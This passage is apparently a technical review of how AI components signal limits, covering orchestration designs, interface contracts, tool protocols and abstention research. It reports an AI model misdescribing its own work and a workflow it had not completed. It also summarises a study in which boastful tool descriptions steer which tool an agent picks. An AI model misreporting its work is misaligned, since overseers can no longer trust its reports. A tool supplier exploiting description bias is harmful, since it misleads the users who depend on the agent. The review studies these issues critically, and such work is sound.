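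Nowaczyk's running example is an agent that looks after the power systems of a fleet of electric vehicles. When a vehicle overheats, the planner guesses that recent fast charging and hot weather have unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes fetching detailed temperature maps and running a simulation. A verifier compares the guess with known faults, and the executor checks that each request has the right fields and permitted values. If the simulated risk is too high, the system may reversibly reduce the vehicle's power and alert the operator. If a check fails or data is missing, the system takes no action, gives a short explanation and passes the case to a person.

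He also wants every discussion between agents to end with a code that records why it stopped, such as agreement, an exhausted budget or a failure to converge. Without the code, a user could mistake the last suggestion before the budget ran out for a conclusion the agents had agreed on.

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) goes further, requiring every component to declare its inputs and outputs, register its capabilities and have no hidden dependencies. Components send messages through a central control layer instead of directly to each other, and the layer checks that each message uses agreed terms and units. In one example, a clinical component recommends "Metformin 500", meaning 500 milligrams of a diabetes drug, and the pharmacy's component records it as micrograms. The control layer would reject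 the message because it has no unit.

A person must approve high-risk actions. If the system recommends changing a dangerous drug, the layer blocks the order until a clinician approves it in writing, and some drugs need a second signature. The system must also detect when a case is beyond its knowledge. In another example, a patient has an unusual mix of symptoms and takes drugs whose interaction is missing from the system's records. The model's confidence is low, so the system gives no diagnosis and instead lists the missing information for the clinician and suggests further tests. Experts later review the case and update the records.

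The two designs respond to trouble in similar ways:

| What goes wrong | Nowaczyk | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A request has the wrong form | Reject it and return an error to the planner | Reject the message |
| An action exceeds a permission | Refuse the action | Refuse, log the attempt and escalate it |
| The evidence is weak or conflicting | Take no action, explain and call a person | Explain what is missing and call a person |
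| A component stops working | Cut it off and fall back to giving advice only | Isolate it and tell staff how to proceed by hand |

All four rows require something the software can detect. A weight loss of 1.2 kg has a number and a unit, exceeds no permission and may come with high confidence, so it would pass even if it were wrong. Nowaczyk writes that strict formats eliminate "a large class of silent failures", but like any format check they miss errors that are correctly formatted. Similarly, a component could be registered as one that "converts scanned letters into text" with no mention of handwriting, unless the interface contract also has to state what the component cannot do.

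The control layer can even hide a warning. Kang and colleagues describe a system in which a model flags possibly fraudulent payments and a set of rules checks the flags. If a flagged payment fits legitimate patterns and breaks no rule, the system lowers its fraud score. This removes false alarms, but a new kind of fraud may also fit those patterns and break no rule, and the system would then lower the score of a payment the model had correctly flagged.

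Neither work tests its design. Nowaczyk argues from engineering principles and other researchers' results. Kang and colleagues use illustrative cases and leave empirical validation and the overhead of running so many checks to future work.

### The capability boundary principle

These designs assume that a component or rule can detect when a limit has been reached. Heller considers cases where only a person can. He argues that when a language model receives a request beyond what its architecture allows, it performs a substitute task and describes the result in the words of the request. He calls this the "borrowed voice". Because the request supplied the only words the model has for what it did, the output reads as though the model had done what the user asked.

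Heller's evidence comes from a research report he produced with Claude, Anthropic's model. In one procedure, Claude had to break each section into small units of meaning and check that the text covered them all, which it did well. Another required what Heller calls relational analysis, which means reading a text as a whole and noticing what its arrangement produces, without looking for anything specified in advance. Claude's findings used the procedure's vocabulary, but none called for revising the source material. An earlier round led by an analyst had produced seven findings that did.

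Heller challenged the result. Claude had put every finding in the category for later sections and avoided the one that would have required reworking finished sections. It had also grouped its observations by topic, though it claimed to have clustered them by their relations. From these problems, Heller concluded that a system that processes text as a sequence of small units cannot do relational analysis, however careful its instructions are.

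Heller believes that such a system cannot recognise this limit, so he proposes preset markers. People keep a list of the kinds of request that have gone wrong, adding new kinds as they discover them. A request that matches the list triggers an alert instead of an answer. Heller admits that a request matching no marker goes through as before. In the referral service, a marker would be a rule that sends all handwritten letters to staff, which helps only after somebody has discovered that handwriting causes problems.

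Heller's larger aim is an ecosystem in which each kind of intelligence contributes what its architecture allows and none hides its limits. He compares it to a building in which concrete bears compression and steel bears tension. In his account, humans design the ecosystem and watch its boundaries because only humans can see them. He also warns that people will lose this ability as they come to rely on fluent output.

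The evidence for these claims is thin. Heller reports one incident from his own project, in a concept paper whose eight references are all to his own unpublished work. He does not say whether anyone had corrected the seven earlier problems before Claude's run, which would have left less to find. He also does not report a second run, or one with another model or a fresh analyst, on the same version. Claude's avoidance of the more demanding category might be a bias that clearer instructions would remove.

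His claim that scaling cannot cross the boundary has even less support. He argues by analogy that a larger model traces more paths through a space, more accurately, but never sees the space itself. He does not compare models of different sizes. He designed the procedure to prevent this kind of substitution and takes its failure as proof that the barrier is architectural, but a badly designed procedure would have failed too.

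A fairer test would be to plant, say, ten contradictions in a long report, each resolvable only by rewriting an earlier chapter. Models of several sizes and human analysts would look for problems without knowing how many there were. If larger models found more, the boundary would move with scale, at least for this task. If models of every size missed the contradictions that the analysts found, Heller's claim would look much stronger. Researchers have separately studied whether models can tell when they are likely to be wrong, which is relevant to his belief that they cannot know their limits.

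The borrowed voice does not depend on his theory. Mythos 5 described the revenue workflow in the words used for a completed job, although running a workflow is ordinary work for the model and requires no relational analysis. A list of requests known to exceed the model's abilities would not have included running the workflow, so no marker would have triggered an alert.

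## Interface contracts that state what a component cannot do

Heller's markers record a limit only after somebody has run into it. Software engineers often try to write limits down earlier, in an interface contract that states what a component assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. Input that doesn't meet those assumptions is nominally outside the component's capability boundary.

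### Design by contract

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) explains the idea with the example of a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kg, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. The contract protects the courier, who need not deal with packages that are too heavy, too big or unpaid. Under what Meyer called the No Hidden Clauses rule, it also protects the customer, who is entitled to delivery after meeting the listed conditions. The courier cannot add others later.

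A routine's precondition states the duties of the code that calls it, and its postcondition states the routine's own duties. For example, one of Meyer's routines adds a node to a tree of data. Its precondition is that the new node exists, and its postcondition is that the parent has exactly one more child than before. A broken precondition is a bug in the caller, while a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine. If a component that reads text has the precondition "printed letters only" and receives a handwritten letter, the fault lies with whoever built the previous step.

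Meyer used this division of duties to argue against defensive programming, in which every routine checks everything, including what its callers have already checked. He argued that redundant checks make software more complex and that complexity brings new faults. In his scheme, a condition belongs either in the precondition or in the routine's own code, never in both.

That advice suits conditions that a caller can test easily, such as whether a node exists. To tell whether a scanned letter is handwritten, a caller needs an image classifier, which can make mistakes. If no caller can reliably check a precondition, stating it settles who is to blame for an unsuitable letter but doesn't keep the letter out. A second check inside a component like the text reader is probably worth the added complexity.

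### Joining two contracts

In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) applied contracts to products such as cars, whose parts come from many suppliers. Designers of one part tend to make hidden assumptions about the others, and the conflicts surface during integration. In a 2008 industry survey they cite, 63.0% of automotive tasks in integration, testing and verification ran late. They say a recurring cause of failure is incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, with failure modes, failure rates and boundary conditions missing. The survey does not show whether contracts would have prevented the delays.

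Mathematically, a contract is a pair $(A, G)$, where $A$ is the set of behaviours in which the component's assumptions hold and $G$ is the set in which its guarantees hold. A behaviour is one complete course of events, such as everything that happens to one referral letter. The symbol $\cap$ means "and", $\cup$ means "or", and $\neg$ means "not".

A component does not have to meet its guarantee $G$ when its assumption $A$ fails, so engineers usually write the guarantee in saturated form as $G \cup \neg A$. This means that either the guarantee holds or the assumption has failed. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) used a proof checker in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* to confirm that this rewriting does not change which behaviours satisfy the contract.

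For two saturated contracts $(A_1, G_1)$ and $(A_2, G_2)$, Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, give the contract of the combined system as

$$A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2), \qquad G = G_1 \cap G_2.$$

The combined system guarantees what both components guarantee. It assumes what both components assume, except in behaviours where one of the guarantees has failed. The exception is there so that the user does not have to ensure something that one component already guarantees to the other.

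The first two components of the referral service show how this works. Let $P$ mean that the letter reaching the text reader is printed, $T$ that the reader's text is right, and $H$ that the record search returns the right patient's history. The reader assumes $P$, so its saturated guarantee is $\neg P \cup T$. The search assumes $T$ and guarantees $\neg T \cup H$. The first guarantee fails when a printed letter produces wrong text, and the second when right text leads to a wrong history. The combined assumption is therefore

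$$A = (P \cap T) \cup (P \cap \neg T) \cup (T \cap \neg H) = P \cup (T \cap \neg H).$$

The last term covers only behaviours that a search never produces if it satisfies its contract. The hospital's only remaining duty is $P$, to send printed letters. The reader ensures $T$, so the hospital does not have to.

Suppose a handwritten letter arrives. $P$ is false, so the reader meets its saturated guarantee whatever characters it outputs. If the text is wrong, the search's assumption $T$ is also false, so the search can return another person's history and still meet its own guarantee. The patient may get a wrong note even though both components satisfied their contracts. An engineer can later trace the error to the letter, which should never have entered the system, but the contracts don't require either component to report it at the time.

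A better contract would require the reader to accept every letter, return correct text for printed ones, and return only a flag for handwritten ones. Incer and colleagues call such a contract a refinement of the old one, because it accepts at least as many situations and guarantees at least as much. Engineers can use a component that meets the new contract wherever the old one applied, and the combined system will still meet its old contract. The search would need a rule for letters that arrive with only a flag.

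If no supplier sells a reader that can flag handwriting, an operation called the quotient works out what the hospital has to add. For a desired contract $(A, G)$ and an existing component with contract $(A', G')$, the missing component has the contract

$$\big(A \cap G',\ (G \cap A') \cup \neg(A \cap G')\big).$$

Suppose the hospital wants to accept any letter and always pass on correct text. Then $A$ contains every behaviour and $G = T$, while the existing reader has $A' = P$ and $G' = \neg P \cup T$. The missing component may assume that the reader keeps its contract, and it must guarantee $(T \cap P) \cup (P \cap \neg T) = P$. This means it must ensure that only printed letters reach the reader, for example by sorting the post and sending all other letters to staff.

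### Guarantees with an error rate

No trained text reader gets every printed letter right, so an honest guarantee has to include a rate. Suppose the reader misreads at most 1% of printed letters, and the search returns a wrong history for at most 2% of letters whose text is right. Let $E_1$ be a misreading and $E_2$ a wrong history despite right text. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, gives

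$$\Pr(E_1 \cup E_2) \le \Pr(E_1) + \Pr(E_2) \le 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03.$$

At most 3% of printed letters therefore go wrong in these two steps. This bound holds whether or not the two kinds of error are correlated, which is useful because components' errors often are. It is also close to the 2.98% that independent errors would give at these limits. The bound is less useful for long chains. With twenty components, each with a 2% limit, it guarantees only that at most 40% of cases fail.

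The 3% applies only when the assumptions hold. Of the hospital's 1,000 daily letters, 940 are printed, and up to 28 of those may go wrong. If all 60 handwritten letters also go wrong, the total is 88 letters, or 8.8%, even though both components meet their contracts.

An error rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose the reader misreads 0.5% of clean printouts and 5.5% of faxes. If a tenth of the printed letters are faxes, the overall rate is 1%. If a surgery's scanner breaks and the share of faxes rises to 40%, the rate becomes 2.5%, although every letter is still printed and the reader is unchanged. The contract should either state the mix behind its error rate or give a separate rate for faxes.

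Breaches are also harder to prove. In Meyer's scheme, one broken postcondition reveals a bug, but one misread letter is compatible with a 1% limit. If the true rate were 1%, 15 or more misreadings in 1,000 letters would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Twenty or more would happen only about 0.3% of the time, so they would be good evidence of a breach. Somebody has to read a sample of the letters to count the misreadings.

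### Documents that describe a component's limits

Suppliers already publish several kinds of document that serve part of a contract's purpose. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed one of the best known, the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. It lists the model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses, and measured performance, broken down by group of people or by condition. A card for the text reader with separate rows for print and handwriting would have shown the hospital the problem before it bought anything. But model cards are read by people, usually when choosing a model, and the components that run later do not act on them.

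Automated driving has a more demanding practice, based on the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather, speeds and times of day. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the term in its standard J3016. Under that standard, a level 3 car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over, and the system must ask them to when it is about to leave its domain. A level 4 system must be able to reach a safe state by itself, for instance by stopping.

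Designers can describe much of a driving domain using conditions that a vehicle can check with its sensors and maps. They could define a text reader's domain in a similar way, by language, scan resolution and whether the text is printed. This is much harder for a general language model, because nobody has a short list of measurable conditions that separates the questions it answers well from the ones it answers badly.

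Agents usually choose tools from short descriptions. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting language models to tools, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists the input fields and their types. The supplier may add an output schema and annotations that describe the tool's behavior. Programs that use the tool must treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. The protocol has no field for a measured error rate. A supplier can state a limit in the description, such as "does not read handwriting", but the protocol does not require suppliers to do so.

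A tool can still signal trouble when it runs. In the July 2026 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a result carries an error flag, and a server can reply that it needs more input before it can finish. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers, the model can read and recover from errors that a tool reports in its result, but errors in the protocol itself never reach the model.

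The older wording of the Model Context Protocol put "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool errors, although the two are hard to tell apart. A proposal to amend the protocol reported that developers handled such cases inconsistently and that useful feedback was getting lost. It proposed treating every invalid argument as a tool error. For example, the language model might ask the record search for a patient born on 31 February. If this is treated as a tool error, the model receives the error and can check the letter again, whereas a protocol error would leave it without an explanation of what was wrong with its request.

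The flag is only as reliable as the code that sets it. In the specification's example, a weather tool returns a temperature for New York with the flag set to "false". A tool with a faulty sensor would return a wrong temperature with the flag set to the same value. The record search that reported an outage as an empty history would also set it to "false".

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, which in version 0.3 of the specification lists the agent's skills. Each skill has a name, a description and tags, and can also include example requests and accepted file formats. The card's "capabilities" field covers technical features, such as sending a reply in instalments, not competence. A text reader's card could list the skill "transcribe medical letters" and the format JPEG, and a JPEG scan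 of a handwritten letter would match the card even if the reader could not read handwriting. The specification has no standard field for error rates, though developers can define extensions that add one.

| Document | Boundary it describes | Measured errors | Signal at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended and out-of-scope uses | Yes, by group or condition | None |
| Operational design domain | Roads, weather, speed, time of day | Not part of the definition | Takeover request or safe stop, at levels 3 and 4 |
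| Tool definition | Input format, with the rest in free text | No standard field | Error flag that the tool sets |
| Agent Card | Skills in free text, accepted formats | No standard field | Task status such as "failed" or "rejected" |

Recent proposals would put more into the machine-readable part. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, want every function an agent can call to have a contract covering its constraints, side effects and failure modes as well as its input and output formats. They argue that people can guess many of these details, while agents need them stated. They also want descriptions short enough to fit in a model's context window, which leaves little room for a long list of exceptions. They do not test whether agents do better with such contracts.

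Brainlife.io, a platform for analysing brain data, already enforces part of such a contract. According to Ghosh (2025), in *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science*, its applications declare the inputs they expect in machine-readable form, and the platform accepts or rejects each data object before the analysis starts. An application that needs one type of brain scan will not run on another, but a scan of the right type that is blurred because the patient moved would need a separate quality check.

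### How wording changes which tool a model picks

When an agent has several tools to choose from, suppliers have a reason to describe theirs favourably. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a favourable description helps. They took tasks from a public benchmark, each with a request and the one tool needed for it. They added a second tool that was identical except for its description, and recorded which one the model called with correct arguments. Even when the descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran each of 258 tasks in both orders.

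One added sentence called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The ratio was 7.8 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. Writing that the tool was "actively maintained" gave ratios of 4.3 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 1.8 to 1 for Qwen. Combining several such edits raised the ratio above 11 to 1 for both models.

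In a comparison of ten models, the boastful sentence had the most effect on o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. O4-mini correctly used the tool with that sentence in 87.2% of cases and the original in 0.0%. The ten models date from 2024 and 2025 and most are small, so newer ones may behave differently.

Because the two tools were identical, choosing the one with the boastful description did no harm, and the share of tasks in which GPT-4.1 used at least one tool correctly hardly changed. That choice would do harm when the tools differ. A model might pass over a text reader whose supplier discloses that it cannot read handwriting, and choose one whose supplier wrote "the most effective reader for medical letters" and did not mention handwriting. Faghih and colleagues did not test descriptions that include a limit, so it is unknown how much disclosing one reduces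 a tool's chance of being chosen. Disclosure might even help on requests where the limit matters, if models give weight to a specific warning.

They doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would solve the problem, because current protocols have no way to ensure that a description matches what the tool does. They suggest giving models a record of each tool's past performance, collected by a trusted third party or by agreement among many agents. Such a record would be closer to a measured guarantee if somebody had checked the past results. Counting only the calls that returned no error would not be enough, because a tool that guesses at handwriting without reporting errors would get a perfect score.

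### When the component changes but its name does not

A supplier can also make a contract out of date by changing the component it describes. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around the code.

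A person could have deleted the marks, so the second drop does not mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. But a component that ran the output directly would have failed, because it relied on an unwritten guarantee that the reply would contain only code. Improvements can also cause failures, as when the supplier fixed its model and the hospital's correction for children's urgency scores became harmful.

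A developer who requests a specific dated version of a model keeps the behaviour they tested until the provider retires that version. The ten criteria of Kang and colleagues require updates to be versioned and reversible, so that operators can return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. The contract should also name the version on which the supplier measured its error rates, and the customer should repeat the measurements before accepting a different version. A service may still switch to a backup model during an outage, so each reply needs to identify the model that produced it.

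Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a new rule that every request carry the version of the protocol it uses. This helps two programs agree on the form of their messages, but the model inside a tool can change while the protocol version, schema and description stay the same.

### What European law requires of suppliers

The hospital cannot write a contract about limits that its supplier does not disclose. Article 25(4) of the EU's 2024 AI Act addresses this for high-risk AI systems, which include some medical uses. The provider of such a system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

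The article does not list error rates, excluded inputs or notice of updates. A provider can argue that it needs all three, because Article 13 requires it to inform the organisations that use its system about the system's accuracy and limitations. How much a supplier discloses will probably also depend on bargaining power, and a hospital software firm has little against a large model developer. The Act lets the EU's AI Office recommend standard contract terms, but using them is voluntary.

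Article 25(4) exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. If the referral service's developers use an open-source text reader, its makers have no duty under Article 25(4) to tell them how well it reads handwriting, so the developers would have to test it on handwritten letters themselves.

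## Components that decline instead of guessing

The stricter contract required the text reader to return only a flag for a handwritten letter. To meet it, the text reader needs a rule for when to abstain, or decline to answer instead of guessing. A good rule weighs the harm from errors against the harm from declining, and depends on how well the component can estimate its own chance of being wrong.

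### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by the engineer C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $C_e$ the cost of a wrong answer and $C_d$ the cost of declining. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs $pC_e$ on average, and declining always costs $C_d$, so declining is cheaper when

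$$pC_e > C_d, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C_d}{C_e}.$$

Suppose sending out a wrong note is 10 times as bad for the hospital as having staff read a letter. The threshold is then 1/10, so the text reader should decline any letter it has more than a 10% chance of misreading. If a letter mentions suspected cancer and a wrong note would be 100 times as bad as having staff read it, the threshold for that letter falls to 1%.

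A component can decide whether to answer by checking whether its confidence is above a threshold, without knowing the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a component that should answer when it is more than 80% sure, so it doesn't matter whether it is 88% or 96% sure.

An error in an estimated probability matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but in real problems they usually aren't, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. It cites work in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), considers the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data. The hospital could instead try several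 thresholds on letters that staff have already read and keep the one that costs least.

### Coverage and selective risk

When a component can decline to answer, its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those answers.

Suppose the text reader can estimate its chance of misreading each of the day's 1,000 letters. It puts this at 1% for 600 clean printouts, 4% for 250 ordinary faxes, 20% for 90 faint faxes and 90% for the 60 handwritten letters. If the estimates are right, different thresholds give these results:

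| Declines above this chance of error | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never declines | 100% | 88 | 8.8% | 880 |
| 50% | 94% | 34 | 3.6% | 400 |
| 10% | 85% | 16 | 1.9% | 310 |
| 2% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 460 |

Lowering the threshold reduces both risk and coverage. Chow's 10% threshold gives the lowest total cost. Lowering it to 2% prevents 10 more errors and saves 100 units, but staff have to read another 250 letters.

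If the reader wrongly estimates its chance of misreading handwriting at 4%, the handwritten letters fall below the 10% threshold. It then answers 910 letters, 70 of them incorrectly, and the total cost rises from 310 to 790.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even when a component's probabilities are unreliable, by checking them against past cases. Suppose the language model gives each letter a probability of being routine, soon or urgent. The hospital wants a set of categories that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. It could proceed as follows:

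1. Doctors label 99 past letters that the developers did not use in training.
2. For each letter, the software calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right category. A high score means the model did badly.
3. The software sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new letter, the software keeps every category that would score 0.85 or less, which means every category with a probability of at least 0.15.

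If the model gives a new letter probabilities of 0.92 for routine, 0.06 for soon and 0.02 for urgent, only "routine" remains and the service can answer. With probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, both "soon" and "urgent" remain, so the service passes the letter to staff.

In general, with $n$ labelled cases and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. If $Y$ is the right category and $C(X)$ the set that the software keeps for input $X$, then

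$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof assumes that the new letter is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 letters is equally likely. The new letter's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but it produces larger sets, so more letters go to staff.

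The 90% is an average over all letters and doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy on the ones the service answers. If the model gives a single category for half the letters, all the errors may fall in that half, and the selective risk could be as high as 20%. Handwritten letters make up 6% of the total, so the service could get every one of them wrong and stay within its 10% error allowance.

The guarantee does not hold at all for handwritten letters if doctors labelled only printed ones, because the two are not exchangeable. The garbled "1.2 kg" might lead the model to give "routine" a probability of 0.95, and the software would then keep only that category. This problem is common at a capability boundary because the calibration data often lacks the kinds of input that lie beyond it. Calibrating separately on handwritten letters would give them their own guarantee, but someone has to know that this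 is needed, and the service has to be able to distinguish handwritten letters from printed ones.

### Why language models guess

A language model can write "I don't know" at any time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers reward it for guessing instead. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability $q$ of being right, a guess earns $q$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever $q$ is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

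They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. Guessing then pays only if

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q > t.$$

With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points. This is Chow's rule with the hospital's losses, where a right answer scores 0, a declined letter −1 and a wrong note −10. Adding 1 to each score gives 1, 0 and −9 without changing which choice is best.

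Kalai and colleagues also show why models make such errors before any benchmark is involved. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to imitate that text to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but not if developers choose models by their scores on benchmarks that reward guessing.

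The paper argues from theory and does not compare models trained under the two kinds of grading. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) applies the idea to training by including a sentence in each prompt that indicates how much reward the model would get for answering "I don't know".

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 factual questions and scored them from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, and declining to answer loses none. The best model in November 2025 scored 4.8. On a later version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43.

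Much of that gain comes from answering more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly, so a score of 43 implies that it got about 24% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers to roughly 70% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

### How often models decline when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, rested on a false premise or lacked a necessary fact. One asked how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers also made standard maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. A small language model judged whether each reply declined to answer, and its judgements matched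 human labels on 88% of a sample.

Appropriate abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a set of medical cases. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. After further training to reason at length before answering, two models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

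The study also supports part of Kalai and colleagues' argument. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved at successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, then fell after the last one, which rewarded answers a program could verify as correct.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones still have the problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading models that handle images and text on 6,069 pairs of a picture and an instruction for a robot. The models declined 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that was not in the picture, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object. Within the GPT-5.4 family, model size again made little difference.

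Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering". The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's abstention and accuracy figures for four of the models.

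| Model | Declined, right answer offered | Declined, right answer removed | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 59% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 99% | 71% |

The risks look high partly because half the questions had no correct option, so a model that never declined would be wrong at least half the time. When there was a correct option and the model answered, the paper's figures imply that GPT-6 Astra was right about 92% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 58%. Astra's higher accuracy may come from declining questions it would have got wrong or from greater knowledge.

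Removing the right answer affected abstention less than the choice of model did. Abstention rose by an average of 5 percentage points across all eight models, and the rise was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra still picked a wrong option 26% of the time when there was no right one. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no expert reviewed a sample, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

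### Can a system know what it cannot do?

Recognising a limit does not always require the missing ability. A text reader that can't read handwriting may easily recognise that a letter is handwritten, just as a person can recognise Chinese writing without reading Chinese. Heller's argument that a system cannot recognise its own limits, because doing so would require the ability it lacks, therefore does not hold in general.

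Language models can also predict, to some extent, which tasks they will fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they solved. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Claude models did improve.

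In a second experiment, models could accept or refuse contracts, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that each model would succeed on half of them, and let it see its earlier results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first but was accepting about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly nothing. The models' decisions were fairly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, so the losses came mostly from estimates that were too high.

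In the third experiment, models gave a new estimate after every step of a long programming task. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models trained to reason did no better than the others. A component's warning may therefore be more useful before it starts a task than halfway through.

These experiments contradict Heller's general claim but not every version of it. They used tasks whose results a program could check, and nobody has run a similar test on the relational analysis he describes. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may estimate better.

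*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Whether a model declines can also depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to answer only when their confidence was above a given threshold. At a threshold of 100%, a model should always decline, but only 13 of 20 paraphrases of the instruction made Gemma 3 27B decline more than 80% of the time. Designers therefore need to test the exact instruction they plan to use.

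### Where a warning can come from

Designers can also add a detector, separate from the component that answers, to give a warning when an input differs too much from those the component has handled well. For the text reader, the detector might convert each scan into numbers for features such as stroke width and line spacing, then measure its distance from the most similar letters in a set that the reader has handled successfully. If the hospital sets the distance limit so that 99% of good letters fall within it, anything beyond it goes to staff. The third option is a list of known hard cases, like Heller's markers.

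| Source of the warning | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The component's own confidence | Hard inputs of any kind, if its estimates are good | Inputs on which it is confidently wrong |
| A detector of unfamiliar input | New kinds of input that nobody has listed | Hard inputs that look ordinary |
| A list of known hard cases | Every input that matches an entry | Anything not yet on the list |

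A clean printout in which the doctor typed "1.2 kg" by mistake would pass all three checks. A letter from a surgery with a new letterhead might trigger the detector even though the reader can handle it. The component's own confidence is the easiest source to obtain, but it is also the most likely to be wrong when the answer is wrong, because the same model produces both.

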